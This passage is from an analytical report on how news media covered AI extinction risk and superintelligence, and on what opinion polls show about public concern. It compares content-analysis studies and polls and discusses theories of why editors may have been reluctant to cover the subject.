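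The researchers had expected they might find hype, but articles saying that AI had disappointed people were more common. The three newspapers hardly discussed superintelligence before ChatGPT.

### A worked example: from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The articles came from 18 popular free websites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The share with a danger-related frame rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent after it. The researchers concluded that coverage had become more focused on risk, and perhaps alarmist.

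This result does not mean that nearly half of all AI articles now warn of disaster, given what the study counted.

"Frame" here means a semantic frame, linguists' term for the small scene that a single word brings to mind, rather than the angle of a whole news story. The verb "warn", for instance, implies a person who gives a warning and something to be warned about. Software marked every semantic frame in each sentence that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out 19 kinds related to danger.

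The 19 kinds of danger-related frame include theft, arrest, weapons and lying, so a positive article about an AI camera that helped the police arrest a thief would count as having one. Another kind, "predicament", usually meant that somebody in the article had used the word "problem".

The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold. That makes roughly 790 articles in the half-year before the launch and 5,050 in the half-year after it. Applying the two percentages to these totals gives about 300 articles with a danger-related frame before the launch and about 2,260 after it. The number of articles with such a frame therefore rose more than sevenfold, while their share of the total rose by only seven percentage points.

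Part of the rise in the share could come from longer discussions of AI, because an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to include a danger word. The researchers' figures imply about 7.4 such sentences per article before the launch and 8.6 after it. Suppose that every sentence has the same chance, *p*, of containing a danger word. Then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^7.4 = 0.377, so *p* is about 0.062

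1 − (1 − 0.062)^8.6 = 0.42

On this assumption, the share would have risen to about 42 per cent even if no sentence had become more alarming. The true effect is probably smaller, because danger words cluster in particular articles. The mix of websites also changed. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles dated from before the launch, so comparing the two half-years partly means comparing different outlets.

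Ryazanov and colleagues also reported a figure that does not depend on length. Danger-related frames rose from 1.76 per cent to 2.19 per cent of all semantic frames in the sentences about AI, so the language did become somewhat more alarming. Words of warning tripled as a share of the total, and words for a risky situation nearly doubled. The rise in words about killing was small enough to be chance, and words for catastrophe became slightly less common.

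None of this shows how much of the danger was extinction. To find out what the danger was, two of the researchers read 400 of the sentences, 200 from each half-year, and sorted them independently. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In the rest, it was often protecting people from some other danger, or the sentence was neutral. The numbers of sentences in three of their categories were:

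| Danger described | Before (each coder, of 200) | After (each coder, of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity, including extinction | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 and 4 | 17 and 16 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |

The share of these sentences that mentioned danger to humanity rose from about 11 per cent to about 17 per cent. In samples of 200, chance alone could occasionally produce a rise of that size. Mentions of vague danger rose much more, and a sentence stating only that AI "poses risks" may or may not refer to extinction.

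Multiplying the danger-related frames by the share of sentences about humanity gives an estimated total of roughly 95 passages expressing the idea before the launch and roughly 1,400 after it, nearly a fifteenfold increase. As a share of the sentences that mentioned AI, these passages rose only from under 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. General news readers would therefore have met the idea far more often than before, but the change would have been much less noticeable to people who read only articles about AI.

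The number of articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share of the total stayed at about 1.9 per cent. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the 22-word statement on extinction was published, so it includes coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the statement.

### How much of the coverage was about the end of humanity?

The highest figure comes from *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,705 texts from six Spanish news sites, from December 2022 to November 2023. They searched these for the word *riesgo* ("risk") and found 547 statements identifying who or what AI might harm. The largest group, 152 statements (28 per cent), was about risks to civilisation and humanity. Another 145 were about risks to individuals, and five were about risks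 to the environment.

The 2,705 texts contained 152 statements about the end of civilisation, fewer than six per hundred texts, so the figure of 28 per cent is not the share of Spanish articles about AI that discussed it. The search word, *riesgo*, also favoured such statements. The statement of May 2023 contained the phrase "risk of extinction", so a Spanish report that quoted it was likely to use *riesgo*, while a report on workers who had lost their jobs to software might not. However, the search would have missed an article that called AI a danger or a threat to mankind without using *riesgo*.

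The studies by García-Orosa, Ryazanov and Allaham seem to disagree by a factor of four, but most of the gap disappears when the totals are comparable. Some figures in the last column below are calculated from the researchers' numbers:

| Study | Period | Out of passages or articles about danger | Out of all AI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Orosa and colleagues | December 2022 to November 2023 | 28% of statements about risk | under 6 statements per 100 texts |
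| Ryazanov and colleagues | December 2022 to May 2023 | about 17% of sentences with danger words | about 3% of sentences |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | 7% of articles that mention a harm | about 3% of articles |

The categories differ slightly because the Spanish one includes severe damage to civilisation as well as extinction. Even so, danger to humanity seems to have been a small part of AI coverage in the two years after ChatGPT's release, but a much larger part of the coverage of AI's dangers.

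In the count by Allaham and colleagues, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent of the articles that mentioned a harm, and lowest in Africa. It was also higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent). Everywhere, economic harm, deception and other risks to society got far more attention.

The same three researchers looked more closely at political leaning in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used articles from six countries and a different list of categories. One category, safety failures and limitations, appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles that mentioned a harm. This category covers everything from a chatbot that is easily fooled to the loss of human civilisation, so the 20 per cent is not a figure for extinction alone. Within the category, left-leaning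 American outlets mostly wrote about faults such as weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets mostly wrote about mass harm or extinction.

Right-leaning outlets raised concerns about misuse of AI even more often, in 43 per cent of their articles. The misuse they feared was often political, such as a government making AI "woke". These outlets supplied only about 6 per cent of the American articles, so their percentages are less reliable than those for the larger groups.

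### Doom or advertising?

Many computer scientists and technologists complain in private about "relentlessly negative coverage" and the press's obsession with killer robots, according to Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism. The Reuters Institute's researchers made a seemingly contradictory complaint, that the press repeats what companies say about their own products.

The Spanish study and Ryazanov and colleagues' hand-sorting of sentences give the best support for the complaint about doom. Both analyses cover the months after ChatGPT's release, when Hinton and the heads of the AI companies were issuing warnings. Both also began by selecting passages about risk or danger, so they show which dangers the press wrote about but not how gloomy its coverage was overall.

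The complaint about advertising rests mainly on samples of all AI articles, most of them from before ChatGPT. Some newer support comes from Carma, a commercial media-monitoring firm, which examined 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets around the world. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, 57 per cent of the articles were positive, and chief executives were both the most visible and the most consistently positive commentators.

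The best test of whether AI coverage is "relentlessly negative" is to compare it with other news. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 articles that turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. All came from the same 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and the AI articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models classified each article as positive, neutral or negative and identified a moral that a reader might draw from it.

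About 33 per cent of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But 41 per cent of the comparison articles, which covered other subjects in the same North American newspapers, were also negative. This suggests that the newspapers' AI coverage was less negative than their coverage of other subjects, and that its negativity partly reflected the tone of their news in general.

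That comparison calls for some caution. In the instructions printed in their appendix, Piper and Pearman ask the models how the story presents AI, which is an odd question about an article on another subject. If the models answered it literally, the 41 per cent may describe passing remarks about AI rather than the tone of other news.

Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles on AI were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when they compared articles of similar tone. Their list of cautionary morals includes privacy, fairness, trust and responsibility, so an article can count as cautionary without discussing catastrophe.

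A story can also fit both complaints. When the head of an AI company warns that AI might kill everyone, the article is negative in tone and its source is from industry. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for leaders, such as "CEO" and "president", rose by about 70 per cent as a share of all semantic frames after ChatGPT's launch. They thought the launch had probably made industry's dominance worse. The language of danger increased in the same months.

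Before 2023, articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product usually emphasised its benefits. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71 per cent of these articles did so, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the reporters' minds, because a reporter covering a launch will call the company, and one covering a scandal will look for the company's critics. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. At The New York Times, 38 per cent of the articles that quoted only interested parties still emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent at The Wall Street Journal.

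João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, and published the results in *Digital Journalism*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers presented AI as bound to transform society, though nobody knew how. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common. Their description of the coverage fits neither complaint.

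Magalhães argues that this sense of inevitability helped the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who want to refuse the technology. This is an interpretation that counting articles cannot confirm or refute, but it explains how an article can frighten readers and still benefit the companies it describes.

Most AI stories were about products, companies and everyday uses, and they often described them in the companies' own terms. A small share mentioned the end of humanity. The number of those stories rose very quickly in 2023 because the total number of AI stories did.

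### What nobody has counted

None of these studies tracks superintelligence by itself from 2000 to the present. Fast and Horvitz's study stops at 2016, and most later studies cover a year or two. Their results cannot simply be combined into one timeline, because the studies use different categories ("loss of control", "existential risk" and "risks to civilisation") and different outlets. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes four standard categories so that researchers can compare the frames they find. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large studies of how people talk about AI are still relatively few.

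A proper count over time would need to use the same outlets throughout and identify articles that discuss the idea, whether or not they use the word. An article can explain I. J. Good's argument without using "superintelligence", and "singularity" also appears in articles about black holes.

The studies described here also leave out the newest events. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines, ends in July 2025. The studies therefore cannot show whether Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 changed the balance of coverage or only led to a week of heavy coverage. Mitch Howe's tally for AI StopWatch is more recent but crude.

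Large studies also tend to leave out newspapers that charge readers. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links. If subscription newspapers cover superintelligence differently from free websites, the largest samples will not show the difference. These samples also omit pictures, so nobody can use them to check Tegmark's complaint about articles illustrated with armed robots.

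The coders recorded whether an article mentioned a danger, and sometimes whom it quoted, but not whether it explained how the danger would arise or gave a good reason to doubt it. A two-sentence item about Musk comparing AI to summoning a demon and Kelsey Piper's long Vox article explaining the danger would each count as one article.

A count also cannot show whether 3 per cent is too much or too little, because that depends on how great the danger is. Someone who thinks extinction is likely within ten years will find the figure absurdly low, while someone who considers the idea a fantasy will find it too high.

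The largest gap in these counts is unpublished articles, because a newspaper's archive doesn't include the ones its editors rejected. The public knows that The New York Times turned down Hawking's op-ed in 2014 only because Tegmark wrote about it. To measure newspapers' reluctance directly, a researcher would need to know how many articles on superintelligence writers had offered, how many editors had accepted, and how those numbers compared with the ones for other subjects. Without those figures, a researcher can't distinguish a newspaper whose editors reject every such article from one whose reporters never propose any.

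## What does the public believe, and does coverage change it?

In 2016 the polling company YouGov asked British adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5 per cent chose robots or artificial intelligence. Hawking, Musk and Gates had made their much-quoted remarks in 2014 and early 2015, but the headlines had apparently had little effect on public opinion. YouGov (2023) was still asking the question after the 22-word statement on extinction, and reported a sudden ten-point rise in the share choosing AI.

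Pollsters rarely repeat a question about AI for that long. Our World in Data, which collects long-run statistics, notes that most surveys measure opinion at a single moment, so changes are hard to track.

### One question, repeated since 2023

On 3 April 2023, a few days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that the survey had first asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and had mentioned the letter's warning of "profound risks", which might have made people gloomy.

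YouGov redesigned the survey and ran it again within days. This time it began with the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI beside eight other threats, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 per cent did. The total came out the same. Later results are from YouGov (2023), from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that reported a YouGov survey, and from YouGov (2025):

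| Date | Americans questioned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

Concern had also stood at 37 per cent in March 2025. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had a similar one, chance could account for a difference of nearly six points, so the six-point rise was only just larger than chance could explain. The newest figures, from September 2026, appear in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. They show that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 per cent of conservatives.

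### From 27 to 75 per cent

Other polls have produced very different figures. The lowest recent figure appears in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the highest comes from a British survey by YouGov. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo News. Two American polls came after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one conducted for Politico, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other.

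| Date | People questioned | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| December 2025 | 1,287 UK adults | AI eventually posing a threat to humanity | 75% concerned |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
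| Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |

Some of the spread comes from the word "concerned", because each person has to decide whether to answer based on how likely the disaster is or how bad it would be. A nervous passenger is concerned about a plane crash but may still know that one is very unlikely.

The disaster named in a question also affects how many people say they are concerned. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac's wording is much easier to agree with, because a threat to survival need not end in extinction, and "potentially" weakens the claim further. In the same month, 73 per cent of all adults were concerned on Quinnipiac's question, compared with 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent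 of conservatives on YouGov's. Unless moderates were far more worried than liberals, which would be odd, the totals differed by well over ten points.

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is also a poor measure of belief in dangerous superintelligence, because someone who fears terrorists using chatbots could have answered yes to the survival question. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents.

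The answer options also affect the result. Politico's 63 per cent consists of 17 per cent who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent who called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent who called it moderate. An editor who counted only the first two groups could accurately report that only 37 per cent of Americans see a serious risk.

Few of these questions set a deadline, though setting one lowers the figure a lot. In a 2023 American survey, about 9 per cent thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. About two thirds thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Many Americans therefore expected something like superintelligence without expecting it to kill everyone within fifty years.

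Adding arguments to a question seems to matter less. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly divided people into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57 per cent among those given no arguments, 61 per cent among those told of the technology leaders' fears, and 60 per cent among those also told the critics' reply. Each group had only about 330 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

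Two results from the same poll are reasons to treat the rest with caution. Forty-three per cent of respondents were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, yet 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 per cent about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because the first question covers every cause. Naming a cause helps people picture the event, and they then report more concern. A quarter of the sample was also at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. When YouGov asked early in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 per cent were concerned, close to its usual figure for AI.

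### Worried when asked

People who say they are worried when a pollster raises a subject may never bring it up themselves. In one British survey, people had to name three likely causes of extinction in the next century without a list to choose from. About 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear weapons. The AI figure is far below the 75 per cent of Britons who told YouGov they were concerned.

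A single poll by The Argument, an American magazine, found that 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so about 2 per cent both thought it likely and gave AI priority. Most of the 6 per cent must therefore have had other reasons for choosing AI, such as jobs.

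Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. People may also have in mind an extinction centuries away, or think that neither they nor the government can prevent it. Some may have ticked "likely" without much thought. In April 2023, 18 per cent of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, but presumably few of them were living as if they believed it.

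The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, after more than two weeks of coverage of Coxon's warning. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it, but his chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

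In Politico's September poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac's poll that month found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans evidently distrust these executives but still think they are sincere about the danger. The two views are compatible, since executives can fear a product and still sell it.

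### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, *Nature* and others argued in 2023 that talk of doom draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to individual readers, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. They published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

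The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about catastrophe and about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs.

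Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more whatever they had read. If the headlines had distracted people as critics feared, the group that read about catastrophe would have cared less about bias and jobs than the other groups did.

Most reporters will have read only the abstract and the press release, which give the direction of these effects but not their size. Size matters most for the effect the researchers did not find. If, for illustration, each comparison involved two groups of 1,000 people and half of them were worried about present harms, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points, so the researchers would probably have missed a real fall of one or two. An experiment of that size can rule out a large distraction from present harms but not a slight one.

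Participants also read the headlines only once, so the results don't show whether the added fear lasts until the next day, or whether years of such headlines would distract people from present harms when a single reading did not. Many participants had presumably seen warnings of extinction in 2023, so any distraction might have happened before they took part. The researchers also reminded everyone of present harms by asking about them, whereas a reader whose newspaper has dropped the subject gets no such reminder.

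The critics' complaint was partly about institutions rather than individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, says the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes and Gilardi have answered the question about individuals, which is the easier part, though it is also where critics usually made their claims with the most confidence.

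### How people who work with AI make sense of it

Polls seldom record the thinking behind people's answers. Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans studied that thinking in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, using 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 long interviews with 44 people who worked with AI. They conducted 30 of the interviews in 2021, before ChatGPT's launch, and 27 in 2023, after it.

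The researchers' software represented each word as a point in space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and then looked for clusters. The five terms nearest to a Twitter cluster they labelled "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Twitter users were evidently still mixing the promise Kurzweil described with the danger Bostrom described. In the newspapers, the terms nearest to a cluster labelled "Dystopia" were different spellings of "science fiction".

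The interviewees said they struggled to keep up with the pace of change, to explain AI to colleagues and relatives, to decide who is responsible for its effects, and to choose between conflicting goals. Asked in 2023 about the future of AI, a policy specialist said he was having difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". People who build or sell AI for a living found it hard to form a view, so it is not surprising that the public's answers change with the wording of the questions.

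The researchers argue that people cope by falling back on simple frames, most of which concern three disputes. The first is whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from data, the second is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a colleague, and the third is whether to slow development or speed it up. In discussing the ethics of AI, interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. Some refused to engage. "I switch off completely", one said of hearing "catastrophic" or any other big-sounding word.

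Simplifying a warning can also turn it into encouragement for investors, as some effective altruists feared publicity would. The researchers cite Sam Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

The researchers say they did not measure whether frames cause anything, so this is a plausible mechanism supported by one good anecdote. The interview sample was also narrow, since they found their subjects through AI events on LinkedIn and 77 per cent were men. One person did all the coding. The study is a better guide to the views of AI professionals than to those of somebody like Ron Theusch.

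### Did the public follow the press?

In Britain, the timing fits the idea that coverage changes what people believe. Few people chose AI as a cause of extinction in 2016, and the number rose sharply in 2023, when newspapers put the risk of extinction from AI on their front pages. But millions of people were also trying ChatGPT in the same months, so either the coverage or ChatGPT could have caused the rise.

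The American dates fit it badly. Forty-six per cent of Americans were already concerned on 3 April 2023, four weeks before the news that Hinton had left Google and eight weeks before the statement on extinction. By November, after the heaviest coverage the idea had ever received, the figure was 43 per cent. YouGov's series does not go back to before ChatGPT, so the chatbot or the pause letter may have raised concern before the first poll, but the front pages in May do not seem to have raised it further. Americans had been watching films about murderous machines for decades, and a large part of the public was probably concerned before newspapers gave the idea much coverage.

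General unease about AI did rise at about that time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 52 per cent again in June 2026, after three more years of coverage that included *AI 2027* and the reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, although adults under 30 kept growing more worried. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

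Coxon's resignation offers another test of whether coverage changes opinion, and the results are mixed. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In late September 64 per cent did, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Different organisations ran the two polls, so opinion may not have softened, but there is no sign of a surge in concern. Quinnipiac asked about harm from AI in daily life in March and again after the resignation, and the answers hardly changed.

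YouGov titled its reports that month *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. People may keep a fairly stable opinion of AI overall while becoming more worried about whichever danger is in the news. If so, polls taken in the week of a scare will overstate its lasting effect.

People's own use of chatbots, rather than the press, may explain their views of AI, but the evidence is mixed. In April 2023, 63 per cent of Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Yet in June 2025 about half of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, and in March 2026 YouGov (2026) found that most people who had never used it expected harm. Age probably explains some of the 2023 gap, since adults under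 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to fear extinction by AI, and young people also tend to use chatbots more. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that use of AI was rising while opinions of it worsened, but the new users may not be the people whose opinions changed.

Politics looks like a stronger influence by 2026. In 2023, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. Three years later, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. Differences in coverage do not readily explain this, since Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets gave existential risk a slightly larger share of their stories about AI's harms. Donald Trump had also become president again, promoted AI as a national priority and dismissed the warnings, which gave conservatives who trust him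 a reason to discount the same headlines that worried liberals.

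## What editorial reasons could make mainstream outlets reluctant?

On 30 March 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone. Four days later, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that it might. The public seems to have taken the idea more seriously than many political journalists, and critics of the press have offered several explanations.

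An editor can keep an idea out of the paper, or print it and signal that no sensible person believes it. IEEE Spectrum gave the singularity a special issue in 2008 and opened it with scorn, so its editors were willing to cover an idea they thought absurd. An editor might also think the danger is real but run nothing about it for a year because nothing newsworthy has happened.

There is little evidence that outlets refused outright to publish pieces about the idea. The best-known case is the 2014 op-ed by Stephen Hawking and his colleagues. Newspapers turn down most op-eds, though not usually those by someone as famous as Hawking. Evidence of how outlets treated the idea once they covered it is much easier to find.

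Some critics think the press is too willing to report claims about AI. In his 2025 newsletter essay *Sincerity Wins The War*, Ed Zitron complained that outlets print whatever AI executives predict. His main example was a forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Axios reported it, and Fortune, Mashable and Business Insider followed. Amodei had cited no research, and Allison Morrow of CNN was one of the few journalists to point this out. Any explanation of reluctance has to account for why the same newsrooms that treated superintelligence as a curiosity for years would run a chief executive's unsupported forecast about jobs within hours.

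### Ridicule

Journalists depend on the good opinion of other journalists, and one who reports an outlandish claim seriously risks looking gullible. If that fear shaped coverage, writers would joke or apologise before treating superintelligence as a serious subject, and they would become less cautious once an eminent person had taken it seriously in public. News desks, which depend on their credibility, would also be more reluctant to cover it than features desks, where an odd subject is an advantage.

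The record fits these reasons fairly well. In 2011 Grossman warned Time's readers that they might instinctively reject the idea, and coverage became more serious after Hinton spoke in 2023. But outlets still covered the idea when it was ridiculed, and the ridicule sometimes helped it get coverage, because a man who plans to live for 700 years makes an entertaining story.

Fear of ridicule is also hard to tell apart from disbelief. A reporter who thinks the singularity is nonsense will make the same jokes as one who secretly wonders about it. What journalists say in private is a better guide, and Shakeel Hashim reported in *The media reckons with AGI* at the end of 2024 that most of them scoffed at the subject. Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI policy, so reporters could have safely confided in him. If many had been hiding a worry from their readers, he would probably have heard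 more of it. This is only one man's impression, but it suggests that most of them didn't believe in the singularity.

### Hallin's three spheres

In *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 book about coverage of Vietnam, the press scholar Daniel Hallin described how journalists sort opinions into three spheres without noticing. The press critic Jay Rosen (2009) explains the model as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, which holds whatever everyone supposedly agrees on, so reporters feel no need to quote an opponent. The ring is the sphere of legitimate controversy, where parties and officials disagree and reporters try to be neutral. The space outside the doughnut is the sphere of deviance, which holds views that journalists and mainstream politicians consider "unworthy of being heard". Reporters leave such views out or present them as radical or impossible, and don't feel obliged to give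 them balanced coverage.

If superintelligence began in the sphere of deviance, reporters would probably have ignored or mocked it at first and later quoted both sides seriously, without anyone announcing the change. Rosen notes that a presidential candidate can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it, which may be why Hillary Clinton's staff dreaded her raising AI in 2016.

Such a crossing seems to have happened in the spring of 2023. Reporters laughed in the briefing room, and two months later the subject was on the front page of The Times. Rosen also argues that political reporters take their sense of what is normal from the professional politicians around them and mistake it for the country's. That would explain how reporters could laugh at something that worried nearly half the public.

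Hallin's model fits the earlier years less well. Journalists put Kurzweil's forecast on the cover of Time and neither excluded nor condemned him. Hallin was writing about political dissent, and Kurzweil's expectation of merging with a computer did not threaten anyone's policy. The laughter came after Yudkowsky had asked governments to bomb data centres, when a reporter asked what the president would do about it. An eccentric forecast seems to become deviant in Hallin's sense only when someone wants the state to act on it.

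The model is also easy to fit to events afterwards, since anyone can see how a newspaper treated an idea and then assign the idea to the matching sphere.

### Waiting for officials

W. Lance Bennett, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range they find in mainstream government debate, looking mainly to officials with enough power to affect the outcome. The theory predicts that journalists will quote both sides when Congress is split, and that coverage will fade when Congress loses interest, even if the situation hasn't changed. Bennett tested the idea on four years of New York Times coverage of American funding for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

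Bennett got one of his clues at a breakfast with Tom Brokaw, the NBC news anchor. Bennett complained that the networks had stopped covering El Salvador once Congress agreed on a policy there, and Brokaw asked what they were supposed to do after Congress fell silent. Brokaw couldn't see how to run the story without officials in it, which isn't the same as censoring it.

Under Bennett's hypothesis, superintelligence would stay out of political news until officials argued about it, and coverage would then follow their argument. This prediction held up to 2013. It also fits the coverage of California's Senate Bill 1047, which focused mostly on the lobbying.

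But the press repeatedly took up the subject before officials did. Hinton's interview appeared two weeks before Sam Altman testified to the Senate, and Jacob Coxon was on television before most senators had commented. In Britain, the investor Ian Hogarth wrote a Financial Times article that spring about a race to "god-like AI". According to *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by an employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the article reportedly helped persuade the government to set up its Frontier AI Taskforce, though the evidence for that is anecdotal.

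The hypothesis fits 2023 much better if Hinton and Altman count as elites along with ministers, as many scholars would count them. It then also explains why Amodei's job forecast spread so fast. But this broader version is harder to refute, since almost anyone a newspaper quotes prominently is an elite of some kind. In Bennett's narrower version, officials seem to have decided when superintelligence became a political story and which questions political reporters asked, but they did not decide whether anyone covered it.

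Bennett thought it reasonable for reporters to give officials' views the most prominence, except when officials ignore what a stable majority of the public wants. YouGov's polls that April found majority support for a six-month pause in some AI development. One month of polling doesn't show a stable majority, but it makes Peter Doocy's question at the White House, which his colleagues laughed at, seem more reasonable.

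### News needs something to happen

Newspapers report recent changes, but a forecast can remain just as true or false for years. Kitzinger and Reilly (1997), in *The rise and fall of risk reporting*, followed coverage of mad cow disease, human genetics research and "false memory syndrome", and interviewed the journalists and their sources. They found the press and television "ill adapted" to sustaining a high level of coverage of long-term threats. Media interest seldom lasted when the science stayed uncertain and officials said nothing.

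Kitzinger (2008), in *The media and public risk*, listed what gets a risk into the news. It helps if the threat could kill many people at once and has victims to interview, a location and something to film. Reporters cover a radioactive leak, for example, but not background radiation. Where there has been no disaster, they turn to official procedures, or to conflict and cover-ups.

Superintelligence meets only some of the criteria on this list. It could kill more people at once than anything else could, but it has no victims yet, no location and no footage, so picture editors have used stills from *The Terminator*. One would expect the press to neglect the subject between events and to give heavy coverage to any event that involves a particular person or a quarrel, and that is close to what happened. Coverage peaked with a conference, a book, a few open letters, the sacking of a chief executive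 and several resignations. One 27-year-old's resignation got far more attention than the July 2026 letter from AI companies' employees.

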